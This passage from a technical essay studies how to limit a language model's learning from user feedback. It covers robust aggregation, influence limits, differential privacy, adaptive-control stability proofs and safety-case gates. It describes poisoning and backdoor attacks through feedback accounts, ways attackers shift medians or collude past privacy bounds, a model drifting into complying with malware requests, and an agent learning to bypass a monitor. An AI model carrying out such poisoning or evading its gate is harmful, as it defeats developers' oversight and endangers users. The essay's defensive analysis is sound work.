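Other users' gradients depend on the current weights, so when an attacker shifts the weights in one update, every later contribution from everyone else changes too. Multiplying the per-update limit by the 1,750 updates that Composer would receive in a year gives 0.035, but this total leaves out those changes.

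The true effect can be much smaller or much larger, as a model with a single weight *w* shows. Suppose *w* starts at 5 and the 999 honest users all want it to stay there, so each has the gradient *w* − 5. When an attacker pushes *w* up, the honest users pull it back. After a year, *w* is only 0.002 higher if the attacker always pushed up than if they always pushed down. Suppose instead that *w* starts at 0 and each honest user has the gradient −*w*, clipped to length 1, so that they push *w* further in whichever direction it has already moved. The attacker's first push decides the direction, and the two possible values after a year are about 23 apart. Training a neural network can involve both kinds of situation, and a developer usually can't tell in advance which one an attacker will find.

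### Medians, trimmed means and Krum

Another approach is to replace the average with a rule that outliers cannot easily move. These rules come from research on distributed learning, where many computers send gradients to a server and some of the computers, called Byzantine, may send anything. *Secure Distributed On-Device Learning Networks With Byzantine Adversaries* (2019) cites a proof by Blanchard and colleagues that a single Byzantine computer can bias an unclipped average by any amount.

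The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each weight separately. The trimmed mean removes the *q* largest and *q* smallest values for each weight, where *q* is the assumed number of malicious sources, and averages the rest. Krum compares whole gradients. As *Fall of Empires* (2019) defines it, Krum adds up the squared distances from each gradient to its *m* − *q* − 2 nearest neighbors, where *m* is the number of sources, and uses only the gradient with the lowest total.

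Suppose four honest sources send 0.7, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 for a single weight, and a malicious one sends 100. With *q* = 1, Krum adds up the squared distances from each value to its two nearest neighbors. The value 1.1 has the lowest total, 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. The last column of the table follows from conditions listed in *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (2019).

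| Rule | Result in the example | Malicious sources tolerated out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 20.8 | 0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.1 | 499 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.13 | 499 |
| Krum | 1.1 | 498 |

A rule that tolerates 499 attackers may still give bad results with far fewer. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning* (2023), the trimmed mean's error bound is proportional to √(α(1 − α)) / (1 − 2α), where α is the malicious share. This factor is about 0.4 when 10% of sources are malicious and about 25 when 49% are. Recruiting more users doesn't remove the error. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) proves a rate for the trimmed mean that includes the term α/√*N*, where *N* is the number of examples per source. That term shrinks only if each source supplies more data, but a consumer product typically has many users who each supply a little.

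Attackers can also shift the median while staying within the range of honest values. Suppose five honest sources send −0.4, −0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.2, with a median of 0.3. Two attackers who both send −0.3 move the median to −0.2, so the update goes in the wrong direction. Rules that treat each weight separately can also miss a change that is small in every weight but large overall, as *SpectralKrum* (2025) describes. For example, a shift of 0.001 in each of a million weights has length 1.

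Krum avoids that problem but does badly when honest sources differ from one another. In *SpectralKrum*'s experiments, a version of Krum averaged 26% to 28% accuracy under attack, worse than the coordinate-wise median. Developers often prefer MultiKrum, an extension of Krum that performs better. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust.

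### Letting sources earn influence

These rules treat a new account and a reliable long-standing user alike. Websites that recommend films or products have faced this problem for decades, because sellers create fake accounts to promote their goods. Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* describes an algorithm called the influence limiter, which gives raters more influence as they prove useful.

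Each time someone rates an item, the algorithm records how far the rating moved the prediction for a target user. If the target later rates the item too, the algorithm checks whether the move made the prediction better or worse. It limits the rater's influence on the next item so that the possible damage is no more than the total improvement the rater has made so far, plus a small allowance *c*/*n*. With *c* = 1 and *n* = 100, a new account can do at most 0.01 of damage. After improving predictions by 0.05, it can do at most 0.06. An attacker with 100 accounts can do at most 1 unit of net damage in total.

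The drawback is that the algorithm ignores part of what honest newcomers contribute until they have a record. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each genuine rater grows at most with the logarithm of *n*/*c*. When *c* is 1, protecting against 10,000 fake accounts instead of 100 therefore roughly doubles the loss. They also proved that any algorithm with the same protection must lose about this much in the worst case, because it takes many ratings to tell an informed person from a random guesser. No useful recommender can therefore resist an attacker with unlimited accounts.

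The influence limiter would be harder to apply to a language model because it needs a later, trustworthy judgment of whether each contribution helped. Cursor can see whether an edit survives in a user's codebase, but not whether the code is secure. The algorithm also counts only a rating's immediate effect, while a poisoned example may cause harm many updates later. And a user could gain enough influence from a thousand small formatting improvements to implant a backdoor, unless the developer tracks influence separately for different kinds of contribution.

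### Differential privacy and colluding accounts

Differential privacy was designed to prevent anyone from inferring from a trained model whether a particular person's data went into it. It also limits poisoning, because a source that leaves almost no detectable trace cannot have changed the model much. A randomized training procedure is ε-differentially private per source if, for every source and every set *S* of possible models,

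P(the result is in *S*, with the source) ≤ *e*^ε × P(the result is in *S*, without the source)

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. To achieve this, a developer can clip each source's contribution and add enough random noise to the update to mask it.

This is a ratio bound, and it covers the model's replies as well as its weights. Suppose that without one user's feedback, the adapted model would give a harmful reply with probability one in a million, averaged over the training noise. With ε = 0.1, that user can raise the probability to at most 1.1 in a million. However, the guarantee does not limit the total effect of learning, because the comparison is with the model that everyone else's feedback would have produced, not with the tested reference model.

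The limit covers a single source, and it weakens exponentially if several sources collude. Each additional account multiplies the factor by *e*^ε, so *k* accounts can raise the probability by a factor of *e*^(*k*ε). With ε = 0.1, the factor is 2.7 for ten accounts and about 22,000 for a hundred. A hundred accounts could raise the probability of the one-in-a-million harm to 2.2%, and with 139 accounts the bound exceeds 100%, so the guarantee no longer limits the probability of that harm. Keeping the factor at 2.7 for a hundred accounts would require ε = 0.01, which takes about ten times as much noise.

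A common version adds Gaussian noise and allows an extra probability δ on the right-hand side, which can weaken the guarantee further, so δ must be well below the harm rate the developer wants to control. The guarantee can also weaken as a source contributes to more updates, because the limits for separate updates add up, as other ratio bounds do. ε must therefore cover everything the source contributes over time.

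The number of accounts one person can open therefore matters as much as the mathematics. A median fails when an attacker controls half the accounts, even if the attacker is one person among thousands. A developer can make extra accounts more expensive by accepting feedback only from paying customers, or by treating all accounts that share a payment card as one source. But an attacker can also pay genuine customers for their votes, which identity checks cannot detect. Resnick and Sami mention a side market for votes that developed around Digg, a site where users rated articles.

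### An attacker who adapts

Many guarantees against poisoning assume that the attacker prepares all the bad data before training starts. But when a model learns online, an attacker can watch how it responds and choose the next example accordingly. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) developed what they describe as the first general framework for certifying a limit on the damage such an attacker can do.

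They assume that each incoming example is poisoned with a fixed probability, and that the attacker knows the current weights θ and can choose any poisoned example *z* from an allowed set. Let θ′ be the weights after the next update. For any function λ of the weights, the attacker's long-run average damage is at most

the largest value, over all θ and *z*, of: damage(θ) + average of λ(θ′) − λ(θ)

The bound holds because the changes in λ largely cancel when summed over a long run, leaving only the damage. The hard part is finding a λ that makes the bound tight.

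Suppose a program estimates a number θ. Honest examples are all 0, the attacker controls 5% of the examples and can send any value *z* from −1 to 1, and each update moves θ a tenth of the way toward the new example. The attacker wants θ to be as high as possible, so the damage is θ. On average, an update changes θ by 0.1 × (0.05*z* − θ). With λ = 10θ, the average change in λ is 0.05*z* − θ, and adding the damage gives 0.05*z*, which is at most 0.05. Therefore, no strategy can keep the estimate above 0.05 on average, and always sending 1 achieves an average of 0.05.

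Bose and colleagues computed certificates for linear image classifiers with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned. Every attack they tried did less damage than the certified maximum. They also tested a reward model, which matters more for language models because a poisoned reward affects everything the language model later learns from it. The reward model used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people scored replies for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. A frozen language model, BERT, converted each prompt and reply into a vector, and only a linear layer on top of it learned to predict the scores. Poor choices of step size and regularization (a penalty on large weights) left this layer vulnerable, and using the certificates to help choose these settings made it more robust.

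The method does not yet cover deep networks, so it could certify a linear reward model but not the language model trained on it. It also bounds only the average damage over a long run, and it assumes the honest data is stable. An attacker could do more damage for a short time, or confine it to a few rare requests. The developer also has to justify the assumed share of poisoned data, which again depends on how many accounts attackers can create or buy.

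### Minority users and rare corrections

A rule based only on how many sources agree cannot distinguish twenty colluding accounts from twenty honest people with an unusual need. Suppose 30 of 1,000 users write in a language the model handles badly. Each one's feedback would raise a certain weight by 1, and nobody else's feedback affects it. Averaging the feedback from all 1,000 users raises the weight by 0.03. Using the median leaves it unchanged, and so does using a trimmed mean that removes the 50 highest and 50 lowest values. If most feedback concerns different subjects, as it may in a general-purpose assistant, the median could be near zero for almost every weight, and the model would hardly learn.

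Differential privacy has a similar drawback. For a single weight with 1,000 sources, a clipping limit of *C* = 1 and ε = 0.1, a standard method adds noise with a typical size of 2*C*/(*n*ε) = 0.02. Twenty people who all push that weight as far as the limit allows also move the average by 0.02, so the noise can mask the effect of their feedback. That effect may still show over many updates, but so may the effect of a sustained attack.

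When a user corrects an answer that was confident and wrong, the correction produces a large gradient, and clipping shrinks large gradients the most. One security expert who points out a dangerous pattern in a model's code may therefore have less effect than ten people who prefer shorter comments. A developer can recover some of the feedback these rules discard by sending outliers to human reviewers. If a reviewer confirms a correction, the developer can add it to the training data as a trusted example that doesn't count toward the original user's cap.

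It may also help to allow different answers for different groups of users. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) presents a protocol that learns which pairs of users should interact, or which users should trust which films and restaurants. It guarantees that all groups of honest users, even those with incompatible tastes, simultaneously do nearly as well as if their members had known from the start whom to deal with. Over *k* interactions per user, the harm each dishonest user does to the honest ones grows at most with *k*^(2/3), regardless of the size of the community.

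Christiano's protocol still guarantees less protection to small groups. The bound on the loss per member is inversely proportional to the group's share of all users, so it is 50 times higher for a group that makes up 1% of the community than for one that makes up half. The protocol also filters interactions instead of training a shared model, and it assumes verifiable identities. A developer could borrow the idea by giving each group of users its own adapter and learning whose feedback to apply to which group. A poisoned vote would then affect fewer people, but an attacker would also need fewer accounts to dominate a small group's adapter.

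## Stability proofs and parameter projection in adaptive control

Autopilot engineers had to deal with learning during operation decades before language model developers did. An aircraft responds differently to its controls at different speeds and altitudes, so some autopilots adjust their own parameters in flight. The theory of such controllers, called adaptive control, includes proofs that, under certain conditions, limiting the parameters also limits behavior. Engineers can often check these conditions. Early controllers that didn't meet them could fail after performing well for a long time.

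### A controller with one adjustable gain

Let *x* be the angle between an aircraft's nose and level flight, and *x*′ its rate of change. The controller applies a correction *u*, and the aircraft obeys

*x*′ = *ax* + *u*

The engineer doesn't know the coefficient *a*. If *a* is 3 and the controller does nothing, a deviation of 1 degree starts growing by 3 degrees per second. The engineer wants the angle to follow a target *m* that obeys

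*m*′ = −2*m* + *r*

where *r* is the pilot's command. This target is the "model" in the method's name, model reference adaptive control. It is a formula for the desired motion, not a tested earlier version of the controller.

The controller uses *u* = −*kx* + *r*, where *k* is an adjustable gain. If *k* equals *a* + 2, the aircraft moves exactly as the target does, so the ideal gain *k*\* is 5 when *a* is 3. The controller has to find a suitable gain from the tracking error, *e* = *x* − *m*, and it does so by the update law

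*k*′ = γ*ex*

where γ sets the speed of learning. If *e* and *x* are both positive, the nose is too high and a larger gain would push it down harder, so the gain rises.

To prove that this works, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero in the ideal state, positive everywhere else, and never increases. Here it is

*V* = *e*²/2 + (*k* − *k*\*)²/(2γ)

Subtracting the target's equation from the aircraft's gives *e*′ = −2*e* − (*k* − *k*\*)*x*, and therefore

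*V*′ = −2*e*² − (*k* − *k*\*)*ex* + (*k* − *k*\*)*ex* = −2*e*²

The update law is chosen so that the two terms containing the unknown ideal gain cancel. Since *V* never increases, its starting value limits the error for all time. Suppose the aircraft starts on target with a gain of 0 and an ideal gain of 5. With γ = 1, *V* starts at 12.5, so the error can never exceed 5 degrees; with γ = 100, the limit is 0.5 degrees. The error must also approach zero over time, because *V* falls at the rate 2*e*² and cannot drop below zero.

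Gibson, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2012), in *Adaptive Systems with Closed–loop Reference Models*, give the same proof for systems with many variables. The proof requires that some setting of the adjustable parameters would make the real system behave like the target, which is called a matching condition. The condition fails if, for example, an aircraft has an unstable motion that none of its control surfaces affects.

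The proof does not guarantee that the gain reaches its ideal value. *V* falls only while there is an error, so the gain stops changing once the error disappears. Suppose the pilot wants level flight (*r* = *m* = 0), the nose starts 1 degree too high, the gain starts at 0, and γ is 1. The gain ends at 3 + √10, or about 6.2, instead of the ideal 5. The aircraft flies level, but *V* is still positive, and a new command from the pilot could bring back an error of up to about 1.2 degrees. The gain is guaranteed to reach its ideal value only if the commands keep varying enough to reveal the difference between the two, a condition called persistent excitation.

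### Parameter drift

The proof so far leaves out disturbances. Suppose the target is again level flight and a steady wind pushes the nose up at rate *d*:

*x*′ = *ax* − *kx* + *d*, with *k*′ = γ*x*²

Once *k* exceeds *a*, the angle settles near *d*/(*k* − *a*). This is never exactly zero, so the gain keeps rising. Substituting the angle into the update law gives *k*′ ≈ γ*d*²/(*k* − *a*)², and the solution is

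*k* ≈ *a* + (3γ*d*²*t*)^(1/3)

With γ = *d* = 1, the gain exceeds *a* by about 14 after 1,000 seconds and by about 144 after a million seconds (12 days). Between those times, the deviation shrinks from 0.07 degrees to 0.007. An engineer who watched only the flight path would conclude that the controller was steadily improving.

The gain also keeps increasing when the disturbance changes direction. Karafyllis and Krstic (2024) show this in *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* by simulating a similar controller with a disturbance that swings back and forth every two seconds. They describe the adjustable parameter as more a controller gain, which can only increase, than an estimate. In *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems* (2024), a controller with four parameters controlled its outputs very well while its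 parameters grew without bound.

### Why a high gain is dangerous

In the equation for *x*, a higher gain is always safe. Real aircraft also have unmodeled dynamics, which are features the equation omits, such as flexible wings and actuators that take time to move. Suppose *a* is 0 and each correction takes effect a tenth of a second late. The controller then responds to where the nose was, and if the gain is above π/(2 × 0.1), or about 15.7, each correction overshoots by more than the last. With γ = *d* = 1, drift takes the gain to that level in about 1,300 seconds, during which the flight appears to improve. The growing oscillation makes *x*² larger, so the update law raises the gain even faster.

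Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, made this problem famous with a set of counterexamples. Their controller is designed for a system with a single slow response, which takes about a second, but the real system also has a fast response that dies out in a fraction of a second. Any positive feedback gain would be stable without the fast response, but with it, any fixed gain above about 17 makes the system unstable. A command that oscillates at about 2.6 cycles per second, the frequency at which the feedback begins to reinforce an oscillation instead of damping it, can drive the gain past this limit. A disturbance in the measured output, even a constant one, can do the same.

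Rohrs and colleagues traced the failures to two "infinite-gain operators", parts of the system in which a bounded signal can produce an arbitrarily large one. The gain update is one example, because it adds up small errors indefinitely. They concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence on real systems. Their paper caused so much argument that the journal that published the 1985 version added a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström. Rohrs's thesis, *Adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, examines a wider class of controllers, including ones that run in discrete steps.

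### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket plane that flew at up to 6.7 times the speed of sound. On November 15, 1967, one went out of control at 230,000 feet and broke up, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. It was the only X-15 with an adaptive controller (Orr, Statler and Barshi, *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, 2014). The controller, the MH-96, kept its gains as high as possible (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*). *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only fatal aerospace accident involving a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

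The investigation does not support reading the accident as a real case of parameter drift, though it may look like one. NASA (2015) reports that it began with an electrical fault. A commercial motor in an experiment on the wing produced sparks in the thin air at high altitude, and these disturbed the aircraft's electronics. The experiment had flown before without trouble, but only at lower altitudes. A cockpit instrument, modified for another scientific purpose, didn't show which mode it was in. Ground staff saw signs of malfunction and didn't tell the pilot. A set of NASA slides also blames managers for not requiring environmental tests of equipment they considered inessential to flight.

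Once the aircraft was in trouble, the adaptive controller entered a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation of constant size, which prevented the pitch from recovering. Engineers had considered the oscillation harmless on its own. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports high reliability over 65 flights but also describes how gains above the critical level led to diverging motions. The accident is therefore good evidence that a high adaptive gain can remove the margin needed to survive another failure, but not that months of slow drift caused the crash.

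Jeb Orr, who worked on the reanalysis, said that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed the limit cycle, which his team studied with an older mathematical method for predicting oscillations. NASA took a more cautious approach for the Space Launch System, its Moon rocket. A controller with fixed gains provides most of the control. An adaptive part makes that controller more responsive when the tracking error is excessive and less responsive when it detects undesirable oscillations. In 2013, NASA tested this design on an F/A-18 jet over more than 100 trajectories that imitated the rocket's flight.

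### Dead zones and leaks

The simplest remedy for drift is a dead zone, which stops learning when the error is small enough for a disturbance to explain it:

*k*′ = γ*x*² if |*x*| > Φ, and 0 otherwise

Landau, Lozano and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptive Control*, cover the dead zone in a chapter on making parameter estimates robust. *Contraction Metrics in Adaptive Nonlinear Control* (2019) adds it to a controller for nonlinear systems. With *a* = 3, *d* = 1 and Φ = 0.1, the gain stops rising at 13, and the wind can then hold the nose at most 0.1 degrees off. But a dead zone never lowers the gain, so if the wind doubles for an hour, the gain rises to 23 and stays there after the wind drops.

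*Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Global Practical IOS and Zero Asymptotic Gain* (2023) combines a dead zone with extra damping. The gain stays finite under any bounded disturbance, and the final deviation is no larger than a level the engineer chooses in advance. But the gain has to rise with the size of the disturbance, so the method doesn't keep it below a fixed limit. That could be a problem for an aircraft with unmodeled dynamics.

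A second remedy, σ-modification, makes the gain leak back toward zero:

*k*′ = γ*x*² − σ*k*

The leak limits the gain but also makes the controller forget what it has learned. In calm air the gain falls until it is too low to keep the aircraft stable, and the nose starts to rise again. Karafyllis and Krstic give a formula for where such a system settles. With the settings from one of their simulations, the deviation stays at about 0.31 even with no disturbance. This offset depends on the unknown coefficient, so an engineer can't calculate it beforehand.

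In 1987, Kumpati Narendra and Anuradha Annaswamy proposed e-modification, in which the leak is proportional to the size of the error:

*k*′ = γ*x*² − σ|*x*|*k*

The leak disappears as the error does, so the controller can keep a gain that works. The table compares these remedies with projection, which caps the gain. The values are for *a* = 3, γ = 1, Φ = 0.1, σ = 0.01 and a maximum gain of 10.

| Remedy | Final gain, steady wind of *d* = 1 | Final deviation, steady wind | Final deviation, calm air |
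|---|---|---|---|
| None | Grows without limit | Shrinks toward 0 | 0 |
| Dead zone | 13 | 0.10 | 0 |
| σ-modification | 6.8 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| e-modification | 11.6 | 0.12 | 0 or 0.03, depending on the start |
| Projection | 10 | 0.14 | 0 |

A leak can pull the gain toward a value other than zero. If the engineer already has a gain *k*₀ that works, the term −σ(*k* − *k*₀) pulls the gain back to *k*₀ and removes the offset in calm air. Elastic weight consolidation applies the same pull to a neural network's weights when every weight is given equal importance.

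### Projection and why it preserves the proof

Projection sets a firm maximum, unlike a leak. If a single gain must stay between 0 and 10, the controller follows the ordinary update law until the gain reaches 10, then ignores any update that would raise it but still accepts updates that lower it.

With several parameters, the controller removes only the part of an update that points out of the allowed set. *Robust adaptive droop control for DC microgrids* (2017), on small electricity networks, keeps the parameter vector θ inside a ball of radius *M*. When θ is on the boundary and a proposed change *y* points outward, the basic formula is

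new *y* = *y* − θ(θ · *y*)/|θ|²

Suppose *M* is 5, θ is (3, 4) and *y* is (1, 0). The dot product is 3, so the projected change is (1, 0) − (3, 4) × 3/25 = (0.64, −0.48). This is perpendicular to θ, so the parameters move along the boundary instead of crossing it.

Stopping updates abruptly at a limit complicates the mathematics, so many controllers slow them as a parameter approaches the limit. In *Model Reference Adaptive Control Allocation for Constrained Systems*, Tohidi, Yildiz and Kolmanovsky (2019) use a buffer zone next to the limit. Within it, they multiply each outward update by 1 − *f*, where *f* rises from 0 at the zone's inner edge to 1 at the limit. If a gain has a range of 0 to 10 and a buffer of width 1, it can rise at full speed at 9 and at 53% of full speed at 9.5, and it stops rising at 10.

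Projection changes the update law, so the terms that used to cancel in the Lyapunov proof no longer do. What remains is

*V*′ = −2*e*² + (*k* − *k*\*)(*k*′/γ − *ex*)

Suppose the gain has reached its limit of 10, the ideal gain is 5, and *ex* is 2. Projection sets *k*′ to 0, so the extra term is 5 × (0 − 2) = −10, and *V* falls faster than it would without projection. The extra term is never positive as long as the ideal gain lies inside the allowed range, because the controller blocks only updates that would move the gain further from the ideal.

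If the ideal gain lies outside the allowed range, projection can cause the failure it is meant to prevent. If *a* is 12, the ideal gain is 14 and the extra term is (10 − 14) × (0 − 2) = +8. The aircraft is stable only with a gain above 12, so with the gain stuck at 10, any deviation grows by a factor of about 7 every second.

With several parameters, the allowed set also has to be convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. From any point on the boundary of a convex set, no other part of the set lies outward, so the outward part of an update can't lead toward the ideal parameters. In a horseshoe-shaped set, the ideal parameters might lie directly across the gap, and the controller would block the direct path to them.

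Projection also gives a limit on the error when there is a disturbance. Let *D* be the largest possible distance between the gain and its ideal value. Since *ed* is at most *e*² + *d*²/4,

*V*′ ≤ −*e*² + *d*²/4 ≤ −2*V* + *D*²/γ + *d*²/4

The last step uses the definition of *V*. When *V* is large, the right-hand side is negative, so *V* has to fall. Eventually

*e*² ≤ *D*²/γ + *d*²/4

With an allowed range of 0 to 10, γ = 100 and *d* = 1, the error ends up no larger than about 1.1 degrees. If the engineer knows the ideal gain lies between 4 and 8 and restricts the controller to that range, the limit falls to about 0.64 degrees. Limiting the parameter therefore limits the aircraft's error, and a narrower range guarantees a lower limit. Gibson and colleagues prove a many-variable version without disturbances, and Tohidi and colleagues include disturbances.

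Faster learning also appears to tighten the limit, but it makes the controls change abruptly, which can set off unmodeled dynamics. Gibson and colleagues reduce this problem by moving the target toward the aircraft whenever the two are far apart. To deal with unmodeled dynamics directly, the engineer has to keep the allowed range below the gain at which those dynamics become unstable. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues proved in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* that a smooth form of projection makes a controller robust to unmodeled dynamics if the system is linear and sensors can measure its full state.

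Tohidi and colleagues show that projection can be safe even if the ideal parameters are outside the allowed set. Their controller divides commands among an aircraft's redundant control surfaces. A wrong parameter multiplies a command of limited size rather than a deviation that can grow, so the resulting error is limited, though it may not shrink to zero.

Choosing the set is often a matter of judgment. Alan, Yildiz and Poyraz (2017), in *Adaptive Pressure Control for Use in Variable-Thrust Rocket Development*, used projection in a controller for rocket gas pressure and tested it on industrial equipment with cold nitrogen. Projection prevented drift in the experiments, but they had no well-defined procedure for choosing the limit. If the limit is too low, the controller can't use the parameters it needs, and if it is too high, the controller can reach dangerous gains.

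### Neural networks in flight

The Lyapunov proof requires the parameter error to enter the equations as a simple multiple, as in (*k* − *k*\*)*x*. A neural network's output is usually not proportional to its weights, so the cancellation fails. The last layer is an exception, as it is with output bounds.

Neural-Fly, which Michael O'Connell, Guanya Shi and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses this exception to fly drones in strong wind. It represents the force of the wind as

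force ≈ *a*₁φ₁(*x*) + … + *a*ₙφₙ(*x*)

A neural network computes the features φᵢ from the drone's state. The researchers trained it on 12 minutes of flight data collected at several wind speeds, using a method that encouraged it to learn features useful in any wind. They then froze the network, so only the coefficients *a*ᵢ change in flight. Each update combines a leak toward zero, as in σ-modification, with corrections based on the tracking error and on the difference between the predicted and measured force.

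O'Connell and colleagues proved that the tracking error shrinks exponentially to a level that depends on measurement noise, how fast the wind changes and how well the network's frozen features can represent the wind's force. The drone flew accurately in winds of up to 12.1 meters per second, about twice the fastest in its training data. Nobody can know before the flight how well the features will represent an unfamiliar wind, so the proof guarantees a small error only if the network generalizes well.

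Other methods adapt every layer. Omkar Sudhir Patil, Warren Dixon and colleagues (2022) derived update laws for the inner and outer weights of a deep network from a Lyapunov function. They approximate the effect of the weight errors with a linear term, which the update law can cancel, and limit the remainder. For example, suppose part of a network computes *b* × *a* × *x*, where *x* is 1 and the ideal weights are both 1, but the current weights are *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.8. The output is 0.72 instead of 1, an error of 0.28. The linear term accounts for 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26 of this error, leaving 0.02.

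This proof relies on projection to keep the weights within a known distance of their ideal values, which limits the leftover error. A separate part of the controller then counteracts the tracking error with enough force to overcome the leftover error. The guarantee therefore depends on an actuator strong enough to correct the network's errors. In a deep network with a large allowed set of weights, the leftover error could be enormous, for the same reason that multiplying the norms of many layers gives enormous output bounds.

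### Conditions that language models lack

The table lists what the proofs use to turn a limit on parameters into a limit on behavior, and what a developer has instead when a language model learns from its users.

| Condition | Aircraft | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| The controller can measure its error | Sensors report the angle many times a second | Users may not notice harm, and third parties can't complain to the model |
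| An equation links parameters to the error | A larger gain pushes the nose harder toward level | One weight affects answers on every subject |
| A known convex set contains ideal parameters | Wind-tunnel data may give a range for the gain | Nobody knows ideal weights or how far away they are |
| Disturbances have a known limit | Engineers can estimate the strongest wind | Users can send any text, and attackers choose it deliberately |
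| Small errors are harmless and correctable | The nose can be a degree off for a second | One wrong command can delete a database for good |

The third condition is a particular problem because the good weight settings of a neural network don't form a convex set. Consider a network with two hidden units that computes *v*₁ReLU(*w*₁*x*) + *v*₂ReLU(*w*₂*x*). With *w*₁ = *v*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = *v*₂ = −1, it returns its input unchanged. Swapping the two units gives different weights but the same function. Halfway between these two settings, all four weights are 0, so the network always outputs 0. A developer could still define a small convex set around one good setting, but would have to know that the set contained weights suited to whatever users ask for next.

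The certified regions for neural networks don't need this condition, because every point in them meets the requirement, wherever the ideal lies. But they guarantee only what the developer could specify and test beforehand. An adaptive controller, by contrast, can keep an aircraft stable even if nobody measured one of the aircraft's coefficients before takeoff, because feedback corrects the controller's mistakes while they are still small.

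Some language model products come closer to meeting these conditions. For example, if a model adjusts only the length of its answers, a program can measure the error exactly, the effect of each adjustment is predictable, and an answer that is too long does little harm. A developer could control these adjustments with a dead zone and a projected range. For harms that are rare, hard to detect and impossible to undo, the feedback would arrive too late, even if the developer knew which way to move the weights.

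## Enforcing a limit and using it as evidence in a safety case

When feedback would come too late to correct a harm, a developer needs evidence that an update is safe before anyone uses it. Engineers present such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Much of the evidence for a language model comes from tests. If the model keeps learning after those tests, the developer also has to show that the results still apply to the deployed version. A limit on learning may help show this.

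### Tests of a model that has since changed

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that current evaluation assumes a fixed model. A government institute tests a model and writes a report, and the developer then releases the same model. If the model learns from its users, it soon differs from the one the institute tested. The essay's example is a coding assistant that at first refuses to write malware. Users sometimes object to a refusal, mostly for legitimate reasons, so a model that learns from user satisfaction gradually learns to comply when users object. The report on its refusals is then wrong, even though nobody has attacked the model.

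Testing the model continually may not solve the problem, because the model could learn from the tests and get better at passing them. The essay suggests limiting how far a model may drift from its tested version and retesting it automatically if it drifts further. It also suggests logging what the model learns and separating the parts that learn from those that implement safety behavior. It does not present any of these ideas as fully developed, and it leaves open how to measure drift.

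Composer only partly fits this argument, because Cursor tests each checkpoint, though briefly, before releasing it.

### Limits written as claims

A safety case has to state each limit as a claim that evidence could show to be false. The table gives four examples.

| Claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| These weights are the ones that testers examined | Matching hashes | The computers that serve users load the hashed files |
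| Every weight lies in the certified region | A certificate, and a check of each weight | The certified requirement captures the harm in question |
| On requests like these, outputs moved by at most this much | Results on a fresh test set | Future requests resemble the test set |
| No source exceeded its share | Logs of each source's contributions | Nobody controls many accounts |

A cryptographic hash is a short number computed from a file. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash, so a matching hash is strong evidence that the weights haven't changed. A simple checksum detects accidental changes but not deliberate tampering.

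Evidence from a test set is statistical. Suppose a developer compares the old and new models on 10,000 fresh requests, and the probability of refusal never changes by more than one percentage point. At 95% confidence, fewer than 3 in 10,000 requests of the same kind would break that limit. The result doesn't show how much the model's behavior might change on those requests.

The measure of change also has to suit the claim it supports. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, consider when a modified model should count as a new one under EU law. They favor scoring the original and modified models on four broad capabilities and adding up the absolute differences. If the scores go from (3, 4, 2, 5) to (3.2, 4, 1.9, 5), the distance is 0.3. They acknowledge that a model's propensities, and therefore its risks,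 can change while its capabilities stay the same. If a model's only change was that it stopped refusing requests, the distance could be zero, so a safety case about refusals would need to measure refusals.

Logs of feedback have to cover the system's whole life, since an attacker can contribute a little in each cycle. A useful entry would record the account, the length of its gradient before and after clipping, and the checkpoint it was used to train. If the developer later discovers that an account was malicious, it can use the log to identify which checkpoints to distrust.

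### Keeping the check away from the learner

A limit is weak evidence if the learning process can change or override it. A penalty in the training objective has this weakness, because a large enough reward can outweigh it and a programming error can disable it unnoticed. The developer can instead put a separate program, called a gate, between training and deployment. The training program submits new weights to the gate but has no permission to edit the gate, the reference model or the logs. If the weights pass its checks, the gate adds a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The computers that serve users load only weights with this signature.

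The gate can be much simpler than the learner. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point out that projection doesn't have to find the nearest point in a certified region, because any procedure that ends inside the region preserves the guarantee. If the region is a box, the gate only has to compare each weight with its lower and upper bounds. A reviewer can read such a program in full, and the guarantee holds even if the training code contains mistakes.

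The gate should check the exact file that users will get, because rounding can push a weight past its limit. For example, if a box allows a weight to be at most 1.2, projection may set it to exactly 1.2, and rounding to bfloat16 then changes it to about 1.203.

Developers also have to keep the gate's verdicts from becoming a training signal. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that an agent that learns from a monitor's scores is in effect training to bypass the monitor. Repeated testing can also let an unsafe version through, even if the model gets no feedback. If each unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 will pass. A check against a certified box avoids this problem because the certificate covers every version in the box.

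### Changes outside the weights

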